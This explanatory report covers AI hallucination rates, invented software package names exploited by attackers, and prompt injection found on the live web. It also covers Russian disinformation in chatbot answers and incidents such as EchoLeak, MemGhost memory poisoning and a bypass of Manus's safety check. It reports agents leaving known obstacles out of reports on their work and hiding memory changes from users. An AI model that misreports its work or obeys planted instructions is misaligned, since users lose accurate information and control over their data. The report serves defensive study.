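A model that beats another on recall can do worse on this test. In CodingFleet's comparison, 12.0% of Claude Opus 4.7's summaries contained such additions, against 9.3% of GPT-5.5's, although Opus 4.7 had the better net score on AA-Omniscience (26 to 20). GPT-5.4 Mini, a smaller model, did better than both, with 5.5%. Summarising requires little stored knowledge, and a model that knows a lot may be more likely to add to the text. CodingFleet also reports that models invented things two to three times as often with step-by-step reasoning switched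 on, so a setting that helps with a hard calculation may be a poor choice when a summary has to be faithful.

These percentages are higher than a year earlier. In August 2025, TechRepublic's *AI Models Least & Most Likely to Invent Information* listed rates between 0.8% and 4.9% for the models it covered. A harder set of documents would also raise the rates, so the increase does not show that models became less faithful. A score from this leaderboard is hard to interpret without its date and the other scores published with it.

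By late 2026, the more demanding tests used long professional documents and graded finished work. One of them, GDP.pdf, grades each task against a detailed list of criteria. In October, Artificial Analysis found that the best model, Meta's Muse Wonder Full, met every criterion in only 33% of tasks. thezvi reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 83% on OfficeQA, a test of questions about documents, and 73% on its harder version. The same model scored 7.2% on the Legal Agent Benchmark, which sets whole legal assignments.

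Subtracting these scores from 100 does not give a hallucination rate, because a memo that omits one required clause fails just as a memo with an invented fact does. Artificial Analysis's own version of the legal test, with 120 private assignments, comes closer to measuring invention because it checks the work against the source documents. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), a material factual error, such as an invented citation, reduces the mark for the assignment to zero. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra passed at more than twice the rate of Fable 5.2, but assignments can still fail for reasons other than invention, so Astra's lead does not establish that it invents less.

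A separate problem is that a model may not answer the same question correctly every time. OpenAI says that, on a test of questions about real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. It got the other 37.5% wrong at least once, and a user who asks only once can't tell whether they got a wrong answer.

### What journalists found in AI news answers

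Web access makes obscure facts easy to find, but the assistant still has to choose good sources and report them correctly. In the largest test of this, the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about current affairs in 14 languages. The broadcasters were members of the Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, or worked with it. They wanted to know whether the faults the BBC had found in a smaller study earlier that year were widespread.

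Professional journalists rated more than 3,000 answers, according to Security Management's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust*. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* gives the main results:

| Finding | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| At least one significant issue of any kind | 45% |
| Serious sourcing problems (missing, misleading or incorrect attribution) | 31% |
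| Major accuracy issues, including invented details and outdated information | 20% |

Quoting the 45% as a hallucination rate would be a mistake, because an answer could count towards it just for crediting a true statement to the wrong broadcaster. The 20% also includes answers with outdated facts, such as the name of a former office-holder. The share of answers with invented details must therefore be lower than 20%, but by an unknown amount.

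Gemini raised the average considerably. It had significant issues in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. If each assistant gave about a quarter of the answers, the average for the other three was still about 35%. The journalists found problems in every language and country they covered.

The judges were not neutral, since broadcasters compete with AI assistants for audiences and have an interest in correct attribution. An outside panel might have called fewer issues significant, but journalists who know a story are better placed than ordinary readers to notice errors in it. The EBU reported some improvement since the BBC's first study but cautioned that the two studies' results could not be compared directly. Developers have since replaced the models behind all these products, so the percentages apply to the 2025 versions. The finding that cited sources do not always support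 the claims attached to them probably still holds.

### Invented software packages

Attackers can exploit some hallucinations. Programmers use packages, ready-made pieces of code that they download from public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). When an AI assistant writes a program, it names the packages the program needs, and it sometimes invents these names.

Suppose the purchasing manager asks for a short script to compare suppliers' price lists, and the script calls for a package that does not exist. Normally the installation fails with an error message. But an attacker may have asked popular models thousands of programming questions, collected the package names they invented and uploaded malicious packages under those names. The installation then succeeds, and the attacker's code runs on the manager's computer. The attacker has not tampered with the model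 or contacted the victim. Uploading is free, and neither registry reviews a newcomer's first package. The practice is called slopsquatting, a word that *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation.

In *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Joseph Spracklen and colleagues made the first large measurement of how often AI models name software packages that do not exist. They generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open-source models did not exist. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names.

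An attacker who wants to exploit invented package names needs ones that AI systems repeat. To measure how often this happens, Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each ten more times. In 43% of cases the same name appeared in all ten runs, and in 39% it never reappeared. An attacker can use a few runs to rule out the names that don't recur, then register the ones that do.

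Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named did not exist, about the same as for the commercial models of 2024. DeepSeek's open-weight model was no worse than its commercial rivals. The five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who registered one could reach users of several companies' products. More than half of the 104 differed by a single character from the name of a real package, which makes them hard to spot by eye.

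The choice of denominator matters here too. Of the package names that OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini mentioned, 5.0% were invented, the highest share of any model tested. But only 2.2% of its responses contained an invented name, the lowest share. It declined to answer or returned no usable code for almost a third of the questions. Churilov also corrected his earlier figures, which were about a fifth too high, mostly because he had counted correct code as wrong when a real package went by a different name inside a program.

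Churilov checked 2,282 invented package names and found that someone had registered 25 of them, about 1%, within roughly six months. At least one of the registered packages contained malware. His list of the 104 shared names had been public by accident for most of that time, with no detectable effect on registrations, although the study was too small to rule out a moderate one. If models suggest the registered names no more often than the others, only two or three responses in 10,000 would name a package registered in that period, and most of those packages were not known to be malicious. An attacker would choose names that models suggest often, which would raise the risk. The models also suggested at least 23 names under which registries had previously found and removed malware.

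The five models date from October 2025 to March 2026, so newer models may do better. People who run smaller models on their own computers probably face a higher rate. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tested such models on 300 prompts, and their detector flagged no packages in 76% of runs. Half of the flagged names already existed on PyPI as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. Their figure is not comparable with Churilov's, because Churilov counted a name as invented only if no package had existed under that name when the model wrote the code.

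Those lookalikes also show the limits of the obvious defence, which is to check that a package exists. *PackMonitor* (2026) describes a system that makes this check while the model is writing, so that the model can only complete names on a list of existing packages. This prevents failed installations and protects against names that nobody has registered yet. But once an attacker has uploaded a package, its name passes the check, so a user still has to look at who published the package, how long it has existed and whether the project's own website links to it.

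### Long tasks, private files and chains of agents

Most of these tests score one answer at a time, but a long report can contain dozens of claims. If each of 50 claims had an independent 1% chance of being false, the report would have about a 40% chance of containing at least one false claim. In practice errors cluster, since misreading one table can make ten figures wrong. Fewer reports may therefore contain errors, but those that do may contain more of them.

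An agent doing a long task also reports on its own work, and a quiz about birthdays does not test those reports. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of such reports, according to a passage of the system card quoted by thezvi. For example, an agent that could not open one of five supplier contracts might deliver a comparison without saying that one was missing. Every sentence in the comparison could be true, so a count of false statements would miss the omission.

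Published scores do not measure how a model handles a firm's private documents, which may contain abbreviations, superseded price lists and scanned forms unlike anything in a public benchmark. The firm can run its own small test with questions to which its staff already know the answers. These can include questions that the files do not answer, to check whether the assistant abstains. Such a test can quickly reveal a serious problem but cannot prove that a system is safe. An assistant that makes no errors on fifty questions could still have an error rate of almost 6%, at the 95% confidence level.

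Errors can also pass from one agent to another. Suppose one agent researches suppliers and writes up its findings, and a second drafts a recommendation from those notes. If the first invents a safety certificate, the second will repeat it. The second agent would still pass a test of faithfulness, because it added nothing to the notes. The manager can catch the error only by checking the supplier's page or, better, checking with the body that issues the certificates.

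## What is being planted on the live web

Laboratory tests plant an instruction where the agent will encounter it. In ordinary use, how often an agent encounters one depends on what people have put on web pages. In April 2026, two teams published the results of large searches for planted instructions in Common Crawl, a public web archive.

### Two searches for hidden instructions

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the archive from October 2025, or 1.2 billion pages on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They looked for 3,963 phrases like "ignore previous instructions" and found 27,860 matches. More than half were false alarms, such as tutorials and news stories about prompt injection. The remaining 12,075 were real instructions, on 9,676 pages from 285 hosts.

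About one page in 124,000 therefore contained such an instruction. The study's better-known total, 15,387 instructions on about 11,700 pages, includes results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. The team searched them only for pages that matched the phrases, so those results help describe the instructions but not estimate how common they are.

The researchers sorted all 15,387 by purpose, counting some under more than one:

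| Apparent purpose | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by demanding nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Object to the copying of personal information or creative work | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose bots, for instance by asking for a telltale phrase | 3,096 | 245 |
| Gain praise, citations or good reviews | 1,521 | 139 |
| Obtain secrets | 13 | 10 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |

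The nonsense included random numbers and the word "cabbage" five million times. A more dangerous group of 157 contained computer commands, some of which would delete files or a database if an agent ran them.

Most of the people writing these instructions seem to be website owners annoyed by automated copying. In the Common Crawl part of the study, site operators wrote 81% of the instructions, while visitors' comments and posts accounted for less than 2%. The purchasing manager therefore has more reason to worry about what a supplier has put on its own page than about a stranger's comment there.

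People reading these pages would rarely notice the instructions. About 70% were in places a browser never displays, such as HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends with a page. Many of the others were in tiny type or the same colour as the background. The instructions also last, since 66% of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already contained an instruction at that time.

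Fifty-four templates accounted for 95% of the instructions, so a filter for those templates would catch nearly everything in the collection. The instructions tried to replace the model's task outright in 99% of cases. Both figures partly reflect the search method, because a search for "ignore previous instructions" mostly finds instructions with that wording.

*AI threats in the wild* describes Google's own search. Its analysts looked for known phrases in monthly archives of 2 to 3 billion pages each, used the company's Gemini model to judge whether each match fit the page's subject or seemed out of place, and checked the results by hand. False alarms were a problem here too. Some warnings about injection are themselves addressed to AI. A report by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, opens with an instruction to AI agents not to follow the commands it quotes.

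Most of what Google found was pranks, self-promotion, guidance for AI summaries and attempts to keep AI agents away. One site directed agents to a page that streams endless text. Few instructions aimed to steal data, and those were crude. Others were meant to delete the files on a user's computer, but the analysts thought they were unlikely to work.

Google also reported that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It did not publish the counts, so the rise could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Its analysts expect attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, since agents are becoming more useful targets and attackers can automate more of the work.

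A later search by the research group Signals Corps covered only HTTP headers. According to IlSoftware.it's *Un sito può dare ordini nascosti agli agenti AI*, the group examined 217 million server responses from a newer Common Crawl archive and found nearly 8,000 sites whose headers contain text addressed to AI systems. Most of these headers are not attacks, so comparing that number with the 285 hosts in the earlier study would exaggerate any growth in attacks. One of the clear attempts at manipulation was an instruction to answer "meow". Another was an instruction to run a command, but it came from a research project that uses the site as a decoy, and the command started a legitimate security checker.

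### How often the planted instructions worked

Khodayari and colleagues also tested 100 different instructions they had found by having 13 models summarise the pages that contained them, giving each model every page in four formats. The models followed the instructions, which could be as harmless as answering in German, in 81 of the 5,200 attempts (1.6%).

The highest rate, 8%, came from three small models that read the pages as plain text. Converting a page to plain text removes the code that shows a line is hidden, so the instruction looks like any other sentence. The two models with private parameters, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini, followed the instruction in only 5 of 800 attempts. Some of the low rates for other formats are less reassuring than they look, because about a quarter of attempts using the server's raw response ended in an error when the input was too long for the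 model. In six attempts, a model warned about the instruction but still followed it.

Combining the two parts of the study gives a rough idea of the everyday risk:

chance that a random page contains an instruction and the model obeys it = 1/124,000 × 0.016 ≈ 1 in 8 million

An assistant that read 100 random pages a day would obey a planted instruction about once every 220 years. But real assistants don't read pages at random, and an attacker can make a page easier to find. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports that the security company Zscaler documented two campaigns in which attackers first pushed their pages up the search results. The trials also tested only summarizing, and an agent that can act might behave differently.

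### Email, files and unfamiliar wording

Both searches relied on known phrases, so they would probably have missed a polite request to leave a cancellation fee out of a summary. Khodayari and colleagues say they could also have missed instructions in other languages, in images, or on pages that a site shows only to AI agents, so they present their count as a minimum.

Common Crawl also leaves out email, private files and most social media. Gavish (2026) warns in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that instructions in such material may influence an assistant without any input from the user. Outside researchers can't search people's inboxes, so they have no comparable count of the instructions planted there.

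Outsiders have found hidden instructions far more often in documents written for a particular decision, where they have been able to examine them. Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* reports that roughly 1% of 196,682 résumés in a May 2026 study contained hidden instructions. That is over a thousand times the rate for web pages. The article also reports that Zhicheng Lin identified 18 academic manuscripts containing hidden prompts meant to win favourable verdicts from reviewers who used AI.

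The difference makes sense because a job applicant knows that software may read the résumé and has something to gain from misleading it. A recruiter with 1,000 applications could expect about ten to contain hidden instructions. The purchasing manager would be in a similar position when using an assistant to compare bids.

### Payment fraud and abandoned package names

Security companies have found more dangerous examples than the two broad searches did. In the same week as Google's report, Forcepoint published ten hidden instructions it had found on live sites. They included orders to wipe files, reveal a secret access key and send $5,000 through PayPal, according to Particle.news' *Researchers Confirm 10 Live Indirect Prompt Injections Targeting AI Agents*.

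Forcepoint is a vendor with a commercial interest in the threat, and its researchers were looking for harmful cases. Ten such cases among billions of pages are compatible with Google's finding that most instructions are pranks or promotion. Help Net Security reasonably treats both reports as evidence that attacks have reached the live web. An instruction to send $5,000 shows that someone hoped to be paid, but Forcepoint's list does not establish that any agent sent the money.

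An attacker can also exploit instructions that a reputable company wrote in good faith. Many software companies publish a file called llms.txt, with instructions for AI agents on how to install and use their products. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* reports that the security firm Pandex checked 8,565 of these files and found 237 references to software packages that were missing, misspelled or out of date. If one of those names is unclaimed, an attacker can register it and control what agents download under that name.

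Pandex published its own harmless programs, which reported back when they ran. The first report came after four minutes, and agents at several very large companies were among those that ran the code. The team also found one case in which somebody had already done the same with real malware. The mechanism resembles slopsquatting, except that the wrong name comes from the product's own documentation instead of being made up by the model. A search for suspicious phrases would not find it, because the file contains only ordinary installation instructions.

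### Promotion aimed at assistants

Commercial manipulation is easier to find because the companies behind it identify themselves. Microsoft discovered the "Summarize with AI" prompts by reviewing 60 days of links to AI assistants in email traffic. The 31 companies worked in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and law, and one sold security products. In the most aggressive prompts, companies went beyond asking the assistant to trust a site and tried to save whole passages of marketing copy, including product features, in its memory.

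Companies don't need technical skill for this. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools, including website plugins and a ready-made code package called CiteMET. Their makers advertise them as a way to "build presence in AI memory". None of the prompts Microsoft reproduces contains a phrase such as "ignore previous instructions", so the web searches would not have caught them.

Microsoft counted prompts but did not report how many people clicked the buttons or received a biased recommendation. The effect varied between assistants and over time. In several cases, the company could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported in its own assistant, Copilot. The safest reading is that dozens of businesses have tried an easy way to influence what assistants recommend, with unknown results.

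A company can also promote itself to AI systems without giving them any instruction. According to Miller's *AI Manipulation* (2026), more than 50 firms offer "generative engine optimisation", which means making content more likely to appear in AI answers. Much of this work is hard to distinguish from ordinary marketing. Fake recommendations in user posts, however, are plainly deceptive. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) reports laboratory tests in which research agents repeated fake recommendations they had read far more readily for a roadside-assistance service than for an unknown cryptocurrency.

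### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-studied planted claims are political. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Very few people read the sites, so researchers suspected they were meant for AI systems. They used the term "LLM grooming" for the tactic of filling the web with falsehoods so that language models repeat them, either from training or from a live search.

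NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, published the first widely cited figures in March 2025. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) tested ten leading chatbots on 15 of the network's false stories and found that they repeated the false claims 33% of the time. The Decoder reports that the chatbots debunked the stories in 48.2% of answers and were inconclusive in 18.2%.

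Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disputed this in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. They objected that NewsGuard had not published all its questions, had chosen obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and had mixed answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. In their own test, they asked four chatbots 13 questions, each four times in Britain and four times in Switzerland.

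*LLMs grooming or data voids?* reports that only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four cited a Pravda site to support a false claim. Almost all the citations came from Copilot. All 34 answers that cited a Pravda site were replies to very specific questions, such as ones about alleged biological laboratories in Armenia, not questions about widely debunked stories.

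Alyukov and colleagues attribute this to data voids, topics on which credible sources have published little or nothing. A chatbot that searches the web for such a topic finds mainly the false version. They argue that if the network had influenced the models more broadly, its sites should have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions. Their explanation fits the laboratory finding that a false document has the most influence when there are few accurate ones alongside it.

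Neither test establishes how often chatbots repeat Pravda's claims. Five of the 13 questions came from NewsGuard and three concerned well-known falsehoods, which made the set easier for the chatbots. Each question accounts for almost 8% of the answers, so replacing one question could have doubled the 5% rate or cut it sharply. The critics call their study preliminary.

The two explanations also overlap. A Lawfare article notes that propagandists can exploit data voids by spreading a story through obscure outlets until search results contain little else, and Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone may create a void deliberately. Their evidence counts against the idea that sheer volume has changed what chatbots say about everything, but it is weaker against the idea that a publisher can influence chatbots' answers by making up events nobody else has reason to cover.

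Later evidence from Germany also suggests that volume achieves little by itself. The public broadcaster NDR found that the network's German site had published more than 800,000 articles in three years, yet chatbots cited the network in only 2 of 30 queries. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports these figures and also states that 250 documents are enough to get information into a model. This misreads the 250-document study, which planted a response to a meaningless keyword rather than a claim about the world.

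But counting citations can miss part of the network's influence. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network's sites in Wikipedia articles and in the notes that X users add to posts. A chatbot could repeat a claim from one of those articles and cite only Wikipedia.

### Four audits from 2026

Researchers have since tested newer chatbots on similar material. AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026) summarises a study by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a US research institute. Miller, Perry and Devine, in *GEO for Geopolitics*, tested five models for the British think tank Demos, using claims from one Russian influence operation that is under sanctions. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) covers six chatbots, which the US broadcaster tested with NewsGuard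 in July. In October, the Global Disinformation Index published GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), on Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large. Their results differ widely, mainly because each audit counted something different:

| Audit | Subject of the questions | What it counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation for Defense of Democracies, in AllSides | Global conflicts | Presence of state-aligned sources | 57% |
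| Miller and colleagues | Claims from one Russian operation | Answers that served the operation's aim | 16.6% |
| NPR | 15 recent false stories from Russia, China and Iran | Answers that did not clearly debunk the story | about 25% |
| GDI | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | Answers that repeated the claim, with or without a warning | about 70% |

An accurate answer about a war may quote a government's own news agency, so the 57% does not measure how often answers were false. GDI's 70% includes answers that repeated a claim with a clear warning. When asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. When Claude repeated a claim, it presented it as true 28% of the time, compared with 48% for Mistral. Those are roughly 20% and 34% of all answers about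 contested claims.

Even these lower figures are high, and GDI chose its questions to find the chatbots' weakest subjects. Answers to the same question also varied widely. When asked the Volnoye question eight times, Mistral gave responses that ranged from finding no evidence for the claim to stating it as fact.

flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a critical blog post, raises a different objection to the Demos result. It accepts that chatbots went along with leading questions about one time in six, but does not accept that Russia deliberately designed the websites for AI systems. Part of Miller's evidence for that claim is that 98% of the pages his team audited let AI crawlers take unlimited text. Ordinary sites that want search traffic often do the same, so this is weak evidence of intent. The false answers are just as bad for users if the websites were aimed at search engines instead.

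NPR's test is the most useful for someone deciding where to look things up, because it included ordinary search. The chatbots left false stories unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did, while the AI summaries above those results did so more often. Among the summaries, Google's did best and Microsoft Bing's did worst. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many answers counted as failures still gave useful context. But context can come too late, as in one answer about Ukrainian soldiers in France, where Meta AI's caution appeared only in the sixth paragraph.

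Blocking known propaganda sites may not solve the problem. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers for which its search returned a listed site fell from 30 of 34 to 1 of 34. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed (10 and 13 of 34, too few to tell apart), perhaps because other sites had repeated the story.

### Attempts compared with successes

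The success of planted claims is better documented than that of planted commands. Anyone can test a planted claim by asking a chatbot about it, and chatbots have repeated false stories in every audit. The two large web searches found thousands of planted commands, mostly trivial, but did not observe any of them affecting a real user. However, Pandex did get real agents to run its code, through installation directions that looked entirely normal.

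Part of the difference may arise because developers train models to ignore instructions from web pages. Models still have to use facts from those pages to answer questions, and a false sentence looks much like a true one. The comparison is limited because search methods miss carefully worded commands, and because the auditors asked about falsehoods on purpose, so their results cannot show how often people encounter them.

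The audits concerned politics, but data voids exist in commerce too. If hardly anyone except the supplier has written about the supplier, the purchasing manager's assistant will have to rely mostly on the supplier's own pages, and a second chatbot will probably find the same ones.

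## Incident and court records

The public record of attacks on AI products consists mostly of flaws that researchers found before any known abuse. Hallucination is much better documented, because courts in dozens of countries have caught people citing cases that do not exist.

### Tay and the word "poisoning"

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot on Twitter that imitated a young American and adapted to the people who wrote to it. Users set out to make it abusive, and within hours it was posting racist and antisemitic messages. Microsoft withdrew it in less than a day, apologised, and said a coordinated attack had exploited a weakness the company had overlooked.

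The joint government guide for AI users presents Tay as an example of data poisoning, but the term fits only part of the episode. Tay posted some of its worst messages because users told it to repeat their words, which is input manipulation and requires no learning. Other offensive remarks appeared in replies to harmless questions, and Tay may have learned those from earlier conversations. Microsoft did not publish the technical details, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the abuse came from each route.

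People who read Tay's posts could also see at once that something had gone wrong. A purchasing manager who receives a plausible but false answer in private has nothing to alert them, so Tay is a poor guide to the risk that poisoned data now poses to users.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Aim Security disclosed it in June 2025, and it is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. According to The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026), an attacker could send an employee one email with hidden text. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, the text made Copilot hand over internal company data, without the employee doing anything else.

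Microsoft rated the Copilot flaw critical and patched it, and nobody reported any real abuse. That makes a large campaign unlikely, but a few thefts could have gone unreported because the attack relied on people using Copilot normally, which gave them little reason to report anything.

### Four studies of agents from July 2026

In July 2026, four pieces of research on AI agents appeared within about ten days. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, covered them together under a headline about four teams breaking agents in four ways. The headline fits two of them, an attack on a browser assistant and an attack on agents' memories. The other two were an experiment with a poisoned model and a count of changes to connectors, the links that let an assistant use other apps.

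The browser assistant Claude for Chrome is an extension that lets Anthropic's model operate a user's browser. Manifold Security found that the extension started certain tasks when it detected a click on a particular button on Anthropic's website, without checking whether a person had made the click. Another extension could therefore forge a click and start any of nine fixed tasks, three of which read the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc or calendar (The Hacker News, 2026).

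The rogue extension needs permission to run code on Anthropic's site, so Constantin's claim that any browser extension could do this is too broad. In the default setting, the user must also approve the task in a box on the screen. The task runs silently only if the user has switched on "Act without asking". Manifold scored the flaw's severity at 7.7 out of 10 in the default setting and 9.6 with "Act without asking" on. Manifold had told Anthropic about the flaw in May, but The Hacker News examined the version available in July and found it still there.

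Manifold demonstrated a forged click but no theft of email, and The Hacker News mentions no victims. Manifold classes the flaw as indirect prompt injection, although the prompts are Anthropic's own and the attacker writes nothing for the model to read. The flaw was the same whether the extension ran Opus, Sonnet or Fable, so training a model to resist planted instructions would not have helped.

The attack on memory, called MemGhost, needed only an email. It targeted a personal agent that checks the user's inbox and keeps notes about the user in files. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) shows one successful run on OpenClaw, an open-source agent. The user asked for a summary of four unread emails, including one from the attacker disguised as the user's own reminder. The agent summarised the other three. Its log shows that it also wrote the attacker's false statement into the user's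 profile, but the chat window did not display such steps.

One of the planted statements was that the user's daily sending limit on the payment service Zelle had risen to $10,000. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the agent saved the falsehood, did not mention it to the user and let it affect an answer in a later conversation. When the agent worked in the background, attacks succeeded in 87.5% of runs on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 and 71.4% on an agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6. A filter for malicious emails missed more than nine in ten of them. Even when the user asked what the agent had checked and done, one model did not disclose the change about a quarter of the time.

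Those tests used invented users and began with the email already in the inbox. After publication, the paper's first author, Yechao Zhang, told The Hacker News that the team had also sent the emails from an ordinary Gmail account to another account it controlled. Some variants went to spam, but the agent saved the false note in more than half the cases. That figure counts only whether the note was saved, so it is not directly comparable with the 87.5%. The result shows that ordinary mail filtering would not have stopped the attack.

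OpenClaw's makers replied that the study had not followed their security advice, which is to let a separate agent, without access to memory or files, read untrusted mail and pass on a summary. The objection is fair for careful administrators, but the advice is less useful to someone who connects a single agent to an inbox, and a summary could still contain the false statement. The problem had already appeared in 2024, when the researcher Johann Rehberger used web content to plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory that made it leak a user's data in later chats. OpenAI closed the leak, but ChatGPT could still save notes from untrusted material.

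In an experiment that had no victims, Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, poisoned a downloadable AI model. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reports that ten poisoned examples were enough to make the model reliably write code that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100. Paxton-Fear needed far fewer examples than the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used because she controlled the fine-tuning, whereas their imagined attacker could only slip text into a much larger training set. A similar attack would put at risk anyone who downloads a model that a stranger has altered and runs the code it writes.

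In the fourth study, *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes*, the security company PromptArmor tracked 2,517 connectors for ChatGPT and Claude over six weeks and found that 931 changed. Many of the changes were harmless, but 21 connectors that could at first only read data gained the ability to create, edit or delete it. Another 283 began adding their own instructions to the text the model reads. Users who had approved a connector rarely received a notice or a new request for consent. PromptArmor sells a service that monitors such changes. It measured what a hijacked agent might be able to do and did not report that anyone had hijacked one.

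Vedomosti's *Четыре исследования выявили возможности для взлома ИИ-моделей* (2026), a Russian summary of the same research, relates all four studies to the "lethal trifecta", in which an agent holds private data, reads untrusted material and can send information out. The idea explains why an agent that reads mail is an attractive target for thieves. It does not cover all of the July research, because a false memory can mislead a user without any data leaving the machine, and a poisoned model can write unsafe code without access to private data.

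### Manus

Manus is an agent that can connect to a user's email and other accounts. It had protection against planted instructions when Salt Labs researchers tested it in 2026. They sent an email with a hidden instruction, and Manus warned the user about it. But the researchers noticed that Manus had begun to follow the instruction before a safety check interrupted it.

They then wrote the instruction in an obscure form of JavaScript that the check did not recognise. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that Manus ran the text as a program while decoding it. The warning appeared only afterwards. A user would only have had to connect a Gmail account and let the agent process a message. An attacker might have run harmful code on the agent's server, with the same access as the agent. Salt Labs ran a harmless test command and reported the flaw through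 Meta's bug bounty programme. The flaw has since been fixed.

The order of events matters more than the trick used, because a warning lets a user stop an action only if it arrives before the action. A buyer who saw Manus flag the first email would have had good reason to think the protection worked.

### The AI tool in the Binance theft

In late October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, partly by using one of the company's own AI tools. They had infected an employee's computer through a fake job interview. According to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026), they used that computer and the AI tool on 20 October to take control of two other engineers' devices. On one of these they found a permission to deploy software, and they used it nine days later to launch the theft.

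Binance's account does not explain what the attackers did with the tool. They may have given it misleading text, or just used an employee's access to a tool that had too many privileges. The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) quotes the company's phrase "compromised internal AI tooling", which could describe either. The article also says the attackers gained control of the engineers' "wallets" rather than their devices. That would make the tool a much more direct cause of the loss, but The Block's more detailed sequence does not support it.

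UA.News' *Expert says Binance’s internal AI was used in hack* reports that Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, considered the internal AI tool the new element in the attack. In his view, the other steps, such as the fake recruiter and the reused passwords, did not need a language model. The theft caused a very large loss and involved an AI tool, but it cannot yet be counted as a case of prompt injection. Binance said it would absorb the loss rather than pass it on to customers.

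### Counting hallucinations in court

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a far longer list, a public database of legal decisions about material that AI made up. Willison (2025) points out in *AI Hallucination Cases* that a case qualifies only if a legal decision confirms the hallucination. Members of the public send in many of the entries, so the list is incomplete.

eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases* (2025) gives totals of 149 in June 2025 and 690 in mid-December. The Los Angeles Times' *How a custody fight over an old dog* reports 1,174 by March 2026 and calls that number almost certainly conservative. Eugene Volokh, a law professor who follows these cases, told the newspaper that thousands more may have escaped notice. In June, an AFP report in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) put the total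 at 1,600, from 35 countries. The latest count comes from Vaquill (2026), a software vendor's blog: 2,184 cases on 10 October, including 1,492 in the United States.

| Date | Cases in the database | New entries per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| March 2026 | 1,174 | about 5 |
| June 2026 | 1,600 | about 5 |
| 5 September 2026 | 2,022 | about 5 |
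| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 4.6 |

People without a lawyer account for 60% of the US cases, according to an analysis by the legal documents company LawDistrict (summarised in Legal Reader, 2026). Most of the filers whose tools Charlotin could identify had used a mainstream chatbot, usually ChatGPT. Specialised legal tools seem more reliable, but UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study that measured hallucination rates of 17% to 33% for leading products.

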